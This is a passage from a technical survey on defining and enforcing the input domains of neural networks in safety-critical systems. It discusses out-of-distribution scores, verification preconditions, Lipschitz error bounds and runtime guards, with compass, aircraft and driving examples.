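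A bounded domain can still have false inclusions nearer the data. The main theorem in *Topological Uncertainty* states that, for common kinds of layer, no entry in a list changes by more than a constant times the largest change in any input coordinate. In the compass network, where no weight is larger than 3, a reading error of 0.01 changes each entry by at most 0.03. Small errors therefore rarely cause false exclusions, except perhaps near the border between two categories, where a small change can switch the average list used for comparison. As with learned features, protecting against false inclusions would require a lower bound on how much the entries change when the input changes.

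No such bound can hold for every network, because two quite different inputs can have exactly the same list. The reading (1.2, 4/15), or about (1.2, 0.267), gives these strengths in the compass network:

- east to A: 2.4
- east to B: 1.2
- north to B: 0.8
- north to A: 0.267

The first three connections form the tree, so the list is (2.4, 1.2, 0.8), the same as for the genuine heading (0.6, 0.8). The two trees use different connections, but the list records only their strengths. Both readings also fall into category A, so they both score 0.15, and their scores would match whatever the average list was. Any threshold that accepts the genuine heading therefore also accepts the faulty one, even though the faulty reading has a length of 1.23, which a working sensor never reports, and points about 13° north of east instead of 53°. The network's confidence is also higher for the faulty reading,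 at 96% compared with 55%.

Storing every training input's list, instead of an average, would not solve this problem. If (0.6, 0.8) were in the training data, the faulty reading would have exactly the same list. Additional layers can separate some of these pairs, because the two readings give the next layer different inputs. But Lacombe and colleagues used only the last two layers of their networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Two images that produce the same input to those layers have the same lists there, however different the images are.

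### Variation between sampled networks

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adapt the idea to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Their program draws 30 sets of weights, computes the lists for the same input under each set, and measures how much the lists vary. The average variance over the layers is the input's predictive topological uncertainty. The calculation uses no stored lists from the training data, but it requires assumptions about how the weights are distributed.

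An unfamiliar input can have a low score. For the centre of the circle, every connection in the first layer has a strength of zero whatever the weights are, so the variance in that layer is zero, the lowest possible value. In a one-layer network, a rule that rejected high scores would therefore always accept the centre. The first-layer variance also depends on the input's scale, and quadruples when the input is doubled.

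Yeh and Yang compute scores for two batches of inputs and test whether the two sets of scores could come from the same distribution, rather than applying a threshold to individual scores. The test sorts both sets and measures the differences between corresponding scores. It then shuffles the scores between the batches many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original. They treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the batches come from different distributions.

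They trained three small networks, one each on house numbers, handwritten digits and clothing, and tested each against four image collections. All nine comparisons with foreign images gave p-values below 0.05. The largest was 0.026, for the house-number network and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the paper's text describes this pair as undetected. Comparisons with familiar images gave 0.976, 0.946 and 0.053, the last for the clothing network, which narrowly avoided a false alarm.

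Yeh and Yang also prove that if two input distributions are close, their score distributions are close too. As with the theorem for Topological Uncertainty, the converse may not hold, because different inputs can produce the same scores. A significant result is evidence that the batches differ, but a non-significant result does not establish that the new inputs belong to the domain.

### Comparing an input with known failures

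*Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference* (Fukushima and Kamata, 2025) applies the score to a domain in the performance sense. The networks receive the masses and radii of 20 simulated neutron stars and estimate how pressure depends on energy density inside the stars. The correct answers are known for simulated stars, so the researchers could label each estimate a success if its error stayed within a chosen tolerance and a failure otherwise.

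They then calculated two average lists, one for successes and one for failures. The test accepts a new input if its list is closer to the average for successes. With the best network and tolerance, the test was right more than 90% of the time on 500 new successes and 500 new failures. The result depended heavily on the network's architecture. A network with four hidden layers of 80 units was worse at recognising failures than one with two such layers, and Fukushima and Kamata could not fully explain why.

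The equal numbers of successes and failures make the test look more useful than it would be in practice. If 10% of estimates fail and the test is right 90% of the time for both successes and failures, it correctly rejects 9% of all inputs and wrongly rejects another 9%, so half of its rejections are false exclusions. The method also needs examples of failures, and a new kind of failure may produce a list closer to the average for successes.

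### What a batch can reveal

Datta and colleagues study the positions of many images in a network's embedding layer, the layer just before its final classification. They expected a well-trained network to cluster familiar images tightly and leave foreign images more scattered. They tested this on two ResNet18 networks, which represent each image by 512 numbers in this layer. One classified handwritten digits, and its foreign images were other handwritten characters from the EMNIST collection. The other classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and its foreign images were photographs from CIFAR-100.

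The table gives the range that contained 95% of the average component lifetimes from 50,000 random batches of 150 images per collection. A component's lifetime is the distance at which it merges with another as connections grow between the images in a batch.

| Images | Digit network | Photograph network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.000–1.118 | 1.452–1.586 |
| Familiar test images | 0.996–1.113 | 1.529–1.719 |
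| Foreign | 1.303–1.460 | 2.272–2.460 |

The ranges for familiar and foreign batches did not overlap. Loops were much less informative because their average and maximum lifetimes overlapped across all three groups.

This separation applies to batches that are entirely familiar or entirely foreign, and it doesn't carry over to decisions about single inputs, such as one runway image from an aircraft. A single image has no other component to merge with, so it has no average lifetime. One foreign image in a batch of 150 also has little effect on the average. To raise the digit network's average from the middle of the training range to its upper end, that image would have to merge at a distance of roughly 10, about nine times the usual value.

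A batch can, however, reveal faults that no test of single inputs can detect, such as a compass jammed at (1, 0). All distances within a batch of its readings are zero, so the average lifetime is also zero, far below the normal value for a turning vessel.

Researchers have also used averages over many inputs to compare models. Lacombe and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to distinguish a different pair of handwritten digits, and gave them images of another pair. On average, the five networks with the lowest topological uncertainty (TU) were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing by confidence instead gave a difference of 6.6 points.

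*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) compared versions of a network saved at different stages of training to test which properties of their embeddings of familiar images predicted accuracy on altered or newly collected ones. The total lifetime of the components had a rank correlation of −0.70 with this accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect reverse ranking. The length of the embedding vectors, which is much easier to compute, had a stronger correlation of −0.91. Both correlations may partly reflect training time, since the most accurate version in one comparison came late in training, at epoch 199.

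An engineer could adapt component lifetimes to single inputs by adding each new image to a fixed batch of familiar ones. The new image stays a separate component until the scale reaches its distance from the nearest image in the batch, so its lifetime is the same as an existing score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) describes this score, which is the distance from a new input to the nearest training input, measured in the layer before the output.

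In the one-layer compass network, the layer before the output is the reading itself. The faulty reading (1.2, 0.267) is 0.33 from its nearest training sample, farther than any genuine heading is from its own, so a threshold of 0.3 on this distance rejects the faulty reading and accepts every genuine heading. Topological Uncertainty can't do this because it gives the faulty reading the same score as a genuine one. The result could differ for larger networks, but Lacombe and colleagues compared their score only with confidence, so their experiments do not show that it is better than nearest-neighbour distance.

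## Domains as preconditions in safety proofs

A membership test limits which inputs the network has to handle, so a safety proof needs to cover only those inputs. Computer scientists write this kind of statement as a Hoare triple:

{x in D} run the network {output satisfies Q}.

In a Hoare triple, if the input x meets the precondition D, the output meets the postcondition Q. This guarantee does not cover inputs outside D, so the system needs some fallback for them.

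*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how programs called verifiers check such statements. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in D whose output violates Q. If it proves that none exists, the triple holds for every input in D, however often each one occurs.

The one-layer compass network can be verified by hand. It computes 2e + n for category A and −e + 3n for category B, so it chooses A whenever 3e > 2n. Let D be the box in which e is between 0.9 and 1.1 and n is between −0.1 and 0.1. The smallest value of 3e − 2n in this box is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5, so the network chooses A for every input in D. Deeper networks are much harder to verify. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

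### What each shape of domain costs

Most verifiers accept linear conditions, such as "the first input is at least 0.9". A box is a short list of such conditions, so a verifier can check one linear condition on the output with a single query. Other shapes can cost more:

| Shape of D | Queries for one linear condition on the output |
|---|---|
| One box | 1 |
| Convex hull | 1, with an extra variable for each sample |
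| Box with a block of dangerous states removed | 3 in the collision-avoidance example |
| Union of balls | 1 per ball |
| Threshold on a smooth score, such as α(x) ≥ ζ | No exact linear query |

In the collision-avoidance example, removing Christensen and colleagues' block of dangerous states leaves three boxes, in which the other aircraft is more than 300 feet above, more than 300 feet below, or within 300 feet vertically but more than 8 seconds from its closest approach.

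A ball is a box if distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. With straight-line distance, the engineer can enclose each ball in a box, but in high dimensions the proof then has to cover a region far larger than the ball.

For the twelve compass headings, we could check whether every input within 0.3 of a training heading gets the same category as that heading. This takes twelve queries, and ten succeed. The ball around the 60° heading fails because it contains (0.6, 0.8), which the network puts in category A, while the 60° heading is in B. The ball around the opposite heading fails for the same reason. These counterexamples aren't necessarily mistakes, since the border between two categories has to lie somewhere.

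Checking the 622,110 anchors of the vertical collision-avoidance system would take 432 days on one processor at a minute per query. Running queries in parallel would help, but joining all the balls into one query with "or" probably wouldn't, because Cordeiro and colleagues report that each "or" drastically increases the computation needed. They also report that a full robustness specification for a small image takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the usual language for queries, so they consider it infeasible to write out regions around every image in a training set. Newer languages let the specification refer to a data file instead, but the verifier still has to check each region.

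### Boxes that people specify

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines a domain as a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. It requires these attributes to be clearly defined and recommends that they be sufficient for the task and that the training data represent the data in use. The last recommendation concerns the distribution of inputs, so this notion of domain isn't purely a set.

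One of the standard's examples is a face detector that needs faces to be at least 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% visible. A program can't check either condition until it has found the face. According to the standard, meaningful ranges are easier to define when each input has a meaning of its own, as in air-traffic collision avoidance. For images, engineers more often verify *local* properties, such as "rotating this picture by up to 5 degrees doesn't change its label", and these guarantees don't extend to other pictures.

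Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, use boxes as preconditions, with ranges set by the system's designer. In one experiment, they trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position ranged from −2.4 to 2.4 during training, but the precondition allowed −10 to 10. For each pair of networks, the Marabou verifier searched for the largest disagreement between their outputs anywhere in the box. The researchers then repeatedly discarded the networks that disagreed most with the others. This procedure removed all 11 networks that performed poorly on a longer, shifted platform and kept three of the five that performed well.

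All 48,000 queries in this experiment finished within the 12-hour limit. In another experiment, on a 30-input controller for internet traffic, all but 12 of the 24,000 queries did. The verifier proves an upper bound on the disagreement between two networks for any distribution of inputs over the box, but it does not prove that either network is right. Amir and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that independently trained networks are more likely to agree when they are correct. This hypothesis is close to Valentin's conjecture and has the same weakness when networks share a default answer.

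Boxes work less well for images. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, report that when the precondition requires only that each pixel lie between 0 and 1, verification always produces counterexamples that experts reject as too far from real pictures, including some images with no texture.

### How far a small error extends

A verifier can check that a network's output is below 25, because that condition involves only the network. To check that the output is within 0.25 of the correct answer, it also needs a formula for the correct answer. For inputs near a training sample, we can instead generalise the earlier argument about a model's error in degrees.

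Let f(x) be the correct answer for x and N(x) the network's output, and suppose that the network's error at a training sample s is at most e. Suppose also that f and N have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_N, so that f changes by at most L_f per unit of distance and N by at most L_N. For any x within r of s,

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |f(s) − N(s)| + |N(s) − N(x)|

≤ L_f r + e + L_N r

= e + (L_f + L_N) r.

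With e = 0.02, L_f = 1 and L_N = 3, the error at distance r is at most 0.02 + 4r. If the system can tolerate an error of 0.25, then r may be at most 0.23/4 = 0.0575. The safety margin therefore sets the radius of the balls, without calibration on held-out data. Each sample can also have its own radius: a sample with an error of 0.15 gets a ball of radius 0.025, and one with an error of 0.25 or more adds nothing to the domain.

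On the circle of headings, balls of radius 0.0575 around the twelve samples exclude the centre and also the faulty reading (1.2, 0), which the larger balls accepted. However, they cover only 22% of genuine headings, and covering them all takes at least 55 evenly spaced samples.

A program can compute an upper bound on L_N from the network's weights, but the bound may be loose. If the true value is 3 and the program can prove only that it is at most 30, the radius shrinks from 0.0575 to about 0.0074. The proof is still valid with a loose bound, but it covers a smaller domain.

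### The constant that nobody knows

The weak point of this argument is the assumed value of L_f. If the engineer assumes 1 and the true value is 10, the error at the edge of each ball could be as large as 0.77, about three times the tolerance. Training data can show that the assumed value is too small, but never that it is large enough. For example, two samples 0.1 apart whose correct answers differ by 0.05 prove that L_f is at least 0.5, but it could be much larger because the correct answer could change abruptly between samples.

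Sometimes the task itself limits L_f, as when the network estimates the direction of the compass arrow in radians. Moving the tip of an arrow of length ρ by a small distance changes its direction by at most that distance divided by ρ. Near the circle, this makes L_f about 1.06 and reduces the permitted radius slightly, to 0.0566. At the centre, an arbitrarily small movement can change the direction by any amount, so no finite constant works there.

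For classification, the correct answer jumps from one label to another, so f has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. If inputs with different labels are always at least τ apart, coding two labels as 0 and 1 gives f a Lipschitz constant of 1/τ on those inputs. The unknown is then τ, which needs the same justification as a Lipschitz constant.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, estimate the missing constant from data. Their networks predict a robot's next state from its current state and command. They bound how fast the difference between f and N changes, rather than bounding f and N separately. The bound on this rate, L, is never larger than L_f + L_N and can be much smaller if the network follows the true behaviour closely. In their one-dimensional example, L is 0.192, no point in the domain is more than 0.363 from a training sample,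 and the largest training error is 0.116. The error anywhere in the domain is therefore at most 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116 ≈ 0.186.

Their trusted domain is a union of balls around the training samples with low errors, and it must be large enough for the robot to stay inside. The planner chooses commands whose predicted next state is inside the domain and at least ε from its boundary, where ε bounds the prediction error. The real next state is therefore still in the domain, so each step's postcondition satisfies the next step's precondition.

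To keep the robot inside its domain, Knuth and colleagues require the radius r to exceed ε. In the worst case ε is Lr + e, so the requirement can be met only if L is below 1 and r is greater than e/(1 − L). With L = 0.5 and e = 0.02, for example, the radius must be more than 0.04. The radius therefore has a minimum, in addition to the maximum set by a fixed error tolerance.

To estimate L, the program does the following:

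1. It draws many pairs of points from the domain and calculates how much the model's error changes between them per unit of distance.
2. It records the largest of these slopes in each batch of pairs.
3. It fits a probability distribution with a finite upper end to the batch maxima, and takes that upper end, plus a margin for uncertainty, as the estimate of L.

The estimate is high enough with a chosen probability ρ, but only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The planner needs three such constants, so Knuth and colleagues state that the overall guarantee holds with probability at least ρ³, or about 97% for ρ = 0.99. They also assume that the robot's true behaviour is deterministic and that the samples are independent.

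This is an assumption about a distribution, although the engineer chooses how to draw the samples and the guarantee doesn't depend on how often the robot visits each state. The program tests whether the fitted distribution matches the batch maxima, but passing that test doesn't rule out a narrow region of very steep slopes that no sample reached. With finite batches, the method gives statistical evidence for L rather than a proof.

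### Comparing the network with interpolation

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes a check that doesn't use L_N. For two adjacent training samples x₁ and x₂, it finds the largest difference between the network's output and straight-line interpolation:

η = max |N(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − αN(x₁) − (1 − α)N(x₂)|, for α between 0 and 1.

A small η means the network doesn't behave erratically between the samples. Dietterich presents this check as part of a method for making accuracy independent of the distribution, in which engineers deliberately collect data from every scenario and add more where the check fails.

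We can combine η with the earlier argument to bound the error on the line between two samples. If the samples are 2r apart, the correct answer differs from its own interpolation by at most L_f r, and the two interpolations differ by at most e, so the error is at most e + L_f r + η. With e = 0.02, L_f = 1 and η = 0.01, a tolerance of 0.25 allows samples 0.44 apart, compared with 0.115 when we used L_N = 3. The check can greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but the bound still depends on L_f, because a network could match its interpolation exactly while the correct answer deviated from its own between the samples.

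The lines between samples also cover very little of a high-dimensional space. Even on the circle of headings, they miss every heading except the sampled ones. A point halfway between two runway photographs is a double exposure, which a camera on an approaching aircraft would not normally produce. Extending the check to the regions between groups of samples would cover more, but Dietterich warns that the available solution methods may not scale.

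### Working backwards from the output

Another approach starts with the postcondition and works backwards. Edsger Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a program as the condition that holds for exactly those inputs that lead to the desired result. For a network N and postcondition Q, the weakest precondition is the set of all x for which N(x) satisfies Q. A Hoare triple with the domain D as its precondition is true exactly when D lies inside this set.

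For the compass network and the postcondition "the category is A", the weakest precondition is 3e > 2n. This half of the plane includes the faulty reading (1.2, 0.267) and arrows of any length. A program can easily test membership by running the network and checking the category, but the test gives no information beyond the output itself. If the postcondition is instead "the output is correct", the weakest precondition is the scope that Guérin and colleagues defined, and we usually can't test membership in it at run time.

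*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool that derives conditions on a network's inputs from the postcondition that its output is at least 0.95. DeepInfer works backward one layer at a time, using a least-squares inverse of the layer's weights to turn a condition on the layer's output into a separate condition on each of its inputs.

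These conditions are not true weakest preconditions, because they neither guarantee the postcondition nor follow from it. Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂ and we want the result to be at least 2. The least-squares solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so treating each value as a lower limit gives x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1. The input (1, 5) satisfies both conditions, but the unit returns −4. The input (0, −3) violates both, but the unit returns 3.

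DeepInfer counts the violations for each feature, compares the counts with a threshold from validation data, and labels the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 networks that classify tabular data about diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit. For the more accurate networks, they report an average accuracy of 0.76 and a recall of 0.98, meaning that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the correct predictions.

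DeepInfer's high recall is less impressive because it also accepted most of the wrong predictions, including more than 80% of them on 24 of the 29 networks. For the first diabetes network, it accepted 33 of 34 wrong predictions, and its accuracy was 78%, the same as if it had accepted every prediction. For the twelve bank-customer networks, its accuracy was between 48% and 52%. The counts warrant caution, since the number of predictions DeepInfer accepted for the first diabetes network is 151 in one of the paper's tables and 108 in another.

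Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violations and the number of wrong predictions across the networks. Much of this correlation is probably due to differences in data set size. The bank-customer networks had 2,116 test cases each and the credit networks had 200, so the bank-customer networks had more violations and more wrong predictions. Among the bank-customer networks, the number of violations ranged from 7,370 to 27,241, while the number of wrong predictions hardly varied.

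DeepInfer therefore proves nothing about the networks. It assumes that violations accompany wrong predictions, and the experiments give little support for this.

### Activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object to using balls around training images as the domain. In their handwritten-digit example, distance is the largest change in any pixel. One test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from the closest training image, but the network labels an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. Any ball around the training image that is large enough to include the test image also includes the altered one, so the verifier can't prove that the whole ball gets the label 1.

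Geng and colleagues instead define the domain by which units in the network are active. A unit in a ReLU network is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. The pattern for a digit lists the units that are active for at least 99% of its training images and those that are active for at most 1%. An image belongs to the digit's domain if it activates every unit in the first group and none in the second. A program can test this by running the network once.

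The verifier Marabou proved that a network with four layers of 256 units assigns the label 1 to every possible image that follows the pattern for 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, whereas Geng and colleagues report that neighbourhoods of the training images cover 0%. Marabou also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits.

The result depends on how strict the pattern is. The table combines the counts for all ten digits, which together have 10,000 test images.

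| Share of training images on which a listed unit must agree | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Test images that follow another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |

Lowering the share adds units to the pattern, so fewer images match it. At 100%, the patterns leave out so many units that a single image can match the patterns of two different digits. At 95%, they exclude most genuine digits.

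The proof concerns only the network's label, not whether every image that follows the pattern for 1 really shows a 1. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the regions they verify can contain garbage images. None of the test images of other digits followed the 99% pattern for 1, which is evidence about familiar inputs but doesn't rule out unfamiliar images that follow it. Results were weaker for the photographs in CIFAR-10, where Geng and colleagues combined 90% patterns with balls ten times the usual radius and ruled out one particular wrong label for three of seven images.

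### Bounds on a late layer

Cheng and colleagues studied a network from Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point for a car to steer towards. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". The postcondition is simple, but nobody can write the precondition, "the road bends to the right", as a condition on pixels. The network is also too large to verify as a whole.

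They solve both problems by starting the proof at a late layer:

1. They run the network on the training images and record the lowest and highest value of each feature in that layer. If a feature takes values between −0.1 and 0.6, those become its limits.
2. They train a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends from the same features.
3. A verifier checks every combination of features within the limits that the small classifier labels as a right-hand bend. If none of them makes the remaining layers suggest steering far left, the proof succeeds.
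4. When the car is driving, a monitor warns if any feature falls outside its limits.

The limits on single features were often too loose because they allowed combinations of values that never occur. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also limited the difference between neighbouring features. These conditions are still linear, so the domain doesn't have to be split into many pieces.

The verifier proved that the network never suggests steering far left under these conditions. It could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on a right-hand bend, and Cheng and colleagues suspect the network itself is at fault.

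The proof covers every image whose features are within the monitor's limits and that the small classifier labels as a right-hand bend, even if the image is nothing like the training data. But the classifier can miss a bend in an unfamiliar image, and the proof doesn't cover missed bends, which the monitor doesn't check for. Cheng and colleagues first assume that the classifier is perfect on all images, then replace this assumption with a probability. If a fraction γ of inputs are bends that the classifier misses, the claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the training images are also safe. Estimating γ requires labelled images that represent driving conditions, so the proof again depends on a distribution.

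The method fails completely for some conditions. A classifier for detecting vehicles in adjacent lanes from the late features did barely better than chance, probably because the network had discarded information that wasn't needed for steering.

### From metres to pixels

In all these methods, people care about conditions in the world, but the verifier works with numbers inside a computer. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the two the embedding gap. They divide a proof about a complete system into three parts:

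1. The system is safe if its controller meets a condition in ordinary units, such as metres.
2. The controller meets that condition if the network meets a corresponding condition on its rescaled inputs and outputs.
3. The network meets the condition on those numbers.

People can prove the first part with general proof software, and a verifier can prove the third. The second is difficult because general proof software handles long lists of numerical conditions poorly, while verifiers don't support arbitrary conversions between units.

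Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current and previous readings, p and q, and returns a change in sideways velocity, v. The car stays on the road if the wind changes slowly enough and the network satisfies this triple:

{|p| < 3.25 and |q| < 3.25} run the network {|v + 2p − q| < 1.25}.

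The limit of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the sensor error. The program rescales positions from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network, so the precondition becomes a box from 0.09375 to 0.90625 in both inputs. The Vehicle tool calculates these limits and produces two queries, one for each way v + 2p − q can violate the postcondition, by being too high or too low.

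Vehicle can do this because the conversion is a simple formula. No such formula converts "the road bends to the right" into pixels. Yang and Rinard could connect the two with tiles because they had a model of how the camera produces an image. Cheng and colleagues had to train a classifier, and the proof doesn't cover its errors.

Even a simple input can have a domain that includes meaningless values. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. Engineers usually let the verifier consider the whole range from 0 to 1, so it may report a counterexample at 0.97, a value that has no meaning for this input. Checking 0 and 1 separately avoids this, but with ten such inputs the verifier would have to check 1,024 regions instead of one.

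A proof may also fail to hold on the computer that runs the network, because many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, whereas computers round them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs for which the rounded calculation violates a property that a verifier had proved for the exact calculation. If rounding changes the output by at most 0.001, proving an error limit of 0.249 for the exact calculation guarantees a limit of 0.25 on the real machine. Someone still has to establish the 0.001 limit for the software and hardware in use, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that even the order of additions can change the result.

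## Enforcing the domain when the model is in use

Proofs that hold inside the domain D protect a running system only if something stops the system from using the model's output on other inputs. A guard does this by running the membership test on each input x. If x is in D, the system uses the model's output. Otherwise it switches to a fallback, such as a conventional autopilot, a human pilot or a controlled stop.

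### How much hazard the guard leaves

If the membership test makes no mistakes, the system can fail in only two ways: the input is inside the domain and the model is wrong, or the input is outside and the fallback fails. Let q be the share of inputs outside the domain, p the model's error rate inside it, and f the fallback's failure rate. Then

hazard = (1 − q)p + qf.

With q = 1%, p = 0.1% and f = 1%, the hazard is 0.00109, or about 11 failures per 10,000 inputs. Without a guard, a model that is wrong on half of the outside inputs would fail on about 60 per 10,000.

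Real tests make mistakes. Let a be the false exclusion rate, b the false inclusion rate, and m the model's error rate outside the domain. If the test's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model and the fallback, they add

(1 − q)a(f − p) + qb(m − f).

With a = 1%, b = 20% and m = 50%, this raises the total to about 22 failures per 10,000 inputs. False inclusions cause nearly all of the increase, although they affect only 0.2% of inputs. If the fallback failed 10% of the time, false exclusions would add slightly more hazard than false inclusions.

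The mistakes may well be related. For example, fog can put a picture outside the domain and also hide the runway from the pilot who has to take over. Engineers should therefore measure f in the conditions that trigger the fallback.

The formula also requires q, a probability that depends on where and when people use the system. Without q, we can only quote the worse of the two failure rates. In this example, that is the 10.8% rate for inputs outside D, rather than the 0.1% rate for inputs inside it. A proof about every input in D can reduce p to zero for the property it covers, but it doesn't change f, b or m.

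### The price of caution

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false exclusion rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. If frames were independent, a false alarm would occur about every ten seconds. The guard could then wait for three rejections in a row, since three in a row would happen by chance only about once in 28 hours.

But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If low sun causes the rejections, all 360 could come in one stretch of 36 seconds, and waiting for three in a row would hardly help. Waiting also delays a necessary switch by 0.2 seconds, during which an aircraft landing at 70 metres a second travels 14 metres.

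Related frames also weaken the calibration of the test. Dario and colleagues divided their data by runway because they found images of the same runway too similar to split between training and validation. Their validation set has 1,458 images but only five runways. Conformal thresholds require exchangeable scores, and taking one image per runway to get them would leave only five scores. With five scores, the lowest false exclusion rate the method can guarantee is one in six.

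Dario and colleagues use three monitors in series:

1. The ODD monitor uses position and attitude sensors to check whether the aircraft is on a normal approach, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10°.
2. The OOD monitor computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
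3. After the network has run, a third monitor checks whether its internal features lie in boxes around the features of correct training detections.

The monitors cover different problems. The ODD monitor can't detect fog or blur added to an image, because neither changes the aircraft's recorded position. It also can't check the written ODD's requirement for clear weather, because the data contain no weather records. The OOD monitor fits a beta distribution to each of its four properties, which reintroduces a parametric assumption, though only in one dimension at a time.

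False exclusions add up across monitors. If each of the three monitors rejects 1% of good frames, together they reject between 1% and 3%, or up to 1,080 frames an hour. Dario and colleagues therefore measure safety gain (the share of dangerous images a monitor removes), residual hazard (the share it misses) and availability cost (the share of safe images it rejects).

### Requirements for the detector

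Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, start from a safety goal for the whole system: within the operating conditions that people specified, the error rate must stay below a set limit. They derive four requirements:

1. Every input that the detector accepts lies within the specified conditions.
2. When the network is uncertain and reports this, its output counts as correct.
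3. When the network is certain, its error rate is below the limit.
4. The detector rejects every input on which the network is uncertain.

Requirements 2 and 3 together achieve the safety goal, because the network is always either certain or uncertain. But they don't restrict the detector. Requirement 4 prevents the detector from accepting an input because it is close to the training data when the network is uncertain about it.

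The detector must therefore accept only inputs that fall within the specified conditions and on which the network is certain. Engineers can check these two requirements separately. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a detector doesn't have to output well-calibrated uncertainties, and that tuning it to do so can waste effort without supporting a safety claim.

A domain built from data can meet requirement 1 by construction if the specified conditions are ranges that a computer can check. The guard then accepts an input only if it passes both the range check and the data-derived test. The 2026 kernel-based ODD of Christensen and colleagues nearly met the requirement without a range check, but it accepted a few points outside the known conditions.

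For images, it may not be possible to write the specified conditions as a formula. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car restricted to Munich. An ordinary detector is unlikely to distinguish a Munich street from one in another German city, so they recommend specifying visible attributes instead, such as the weather or the features of pedestrians. The system could also check the city with satellite navigation, much as Dario and colleagues check the aircraft's position.

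Requirement 4 depends on the network, so distance from the training data alone can't establish it. Cheng and colleagues suggest making small random changes to an input with a known answer and testing whether the network's predictions stay correct. This gives evidence for individual inputs, but to cover the whole accepted set, the engineer needs a proof for each region or a statistical test.

Such a test needs inputs from outside the specified conditions. Cheng and colleagues propose collecting them by first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners use in all reasonable situations, and later enabling automated driving in a narrower domain. If the detector accepted none of 3,000 independent outside inputs, we could be 95% confident that its false inclusion rate was below 0.1%. Frames from a single snowy drive aren't independent, so 3,000 of them would be far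 weaker evidence. The result also wouldn't cover conditions the fleet never encountered.

Both requirements on the detector limit only false inclusions, so the engineer must add a limit on false exclusions.

### From the aircraft to the model

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe how engineers decide in stages which of an aircraft's operating conditions the model will handle. Engineers allocate parts of the aircraft's operational domain to a subsystem, then to a machine-learning constituent, and finally to the model. The constituent includes the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

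Their example is a function used during takeoff. The constituent's domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few recorded takeoffs below sea level to train the model on, so its domain starts at 0 feet. A takeoff at −500 feet is therefore outside the model's domain but inside the constituent's, and the constituent has to use another function. The surrounding subsystem has to handle any input outside the constituent's domain. Each level therefore needs a fallback for the inputs that the level below can't handle.

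The ranges can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the engineers must either exclude these aircraft or extend the domain to about Mach 0.5. Conversely, the combination of Mach 0 and 15,000 feet is within both ranges, but Kaakai and colleagues exclude it because no airport has a runway that high.

Some faults put a bad input inside the domain before it reaches the guard. If a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, a range check accepts the result. Kaakai and colleagues recommend comparing independent sensors of different kinds to catch such errors. A missing parameter is harder to handle. In their example, the ODD omits air temperature, and the model responds to Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet as if the speed were Mach 0.225. They note that if a monitor could detect such cases, the engineers would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD.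 The guard might still detect an impossible output, but not a wrong output that looks normal.

The takeoff example also shows how recorded data can include unsafe conditions and omit safe ones, as Christensen and colleagues warned. A cargo aircraft that exceeded the intended speed leaves the same kind of record as one that didn't, and takeoffs below sea level are missing from the data if nobody made any, even if they would have been safe. Data generated for a purpose can also fall outside the intended domain. Of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the runway data set, only 7,868 (64%) fell within Dario and colleagues' approach limits, and the team removed the rest before training.

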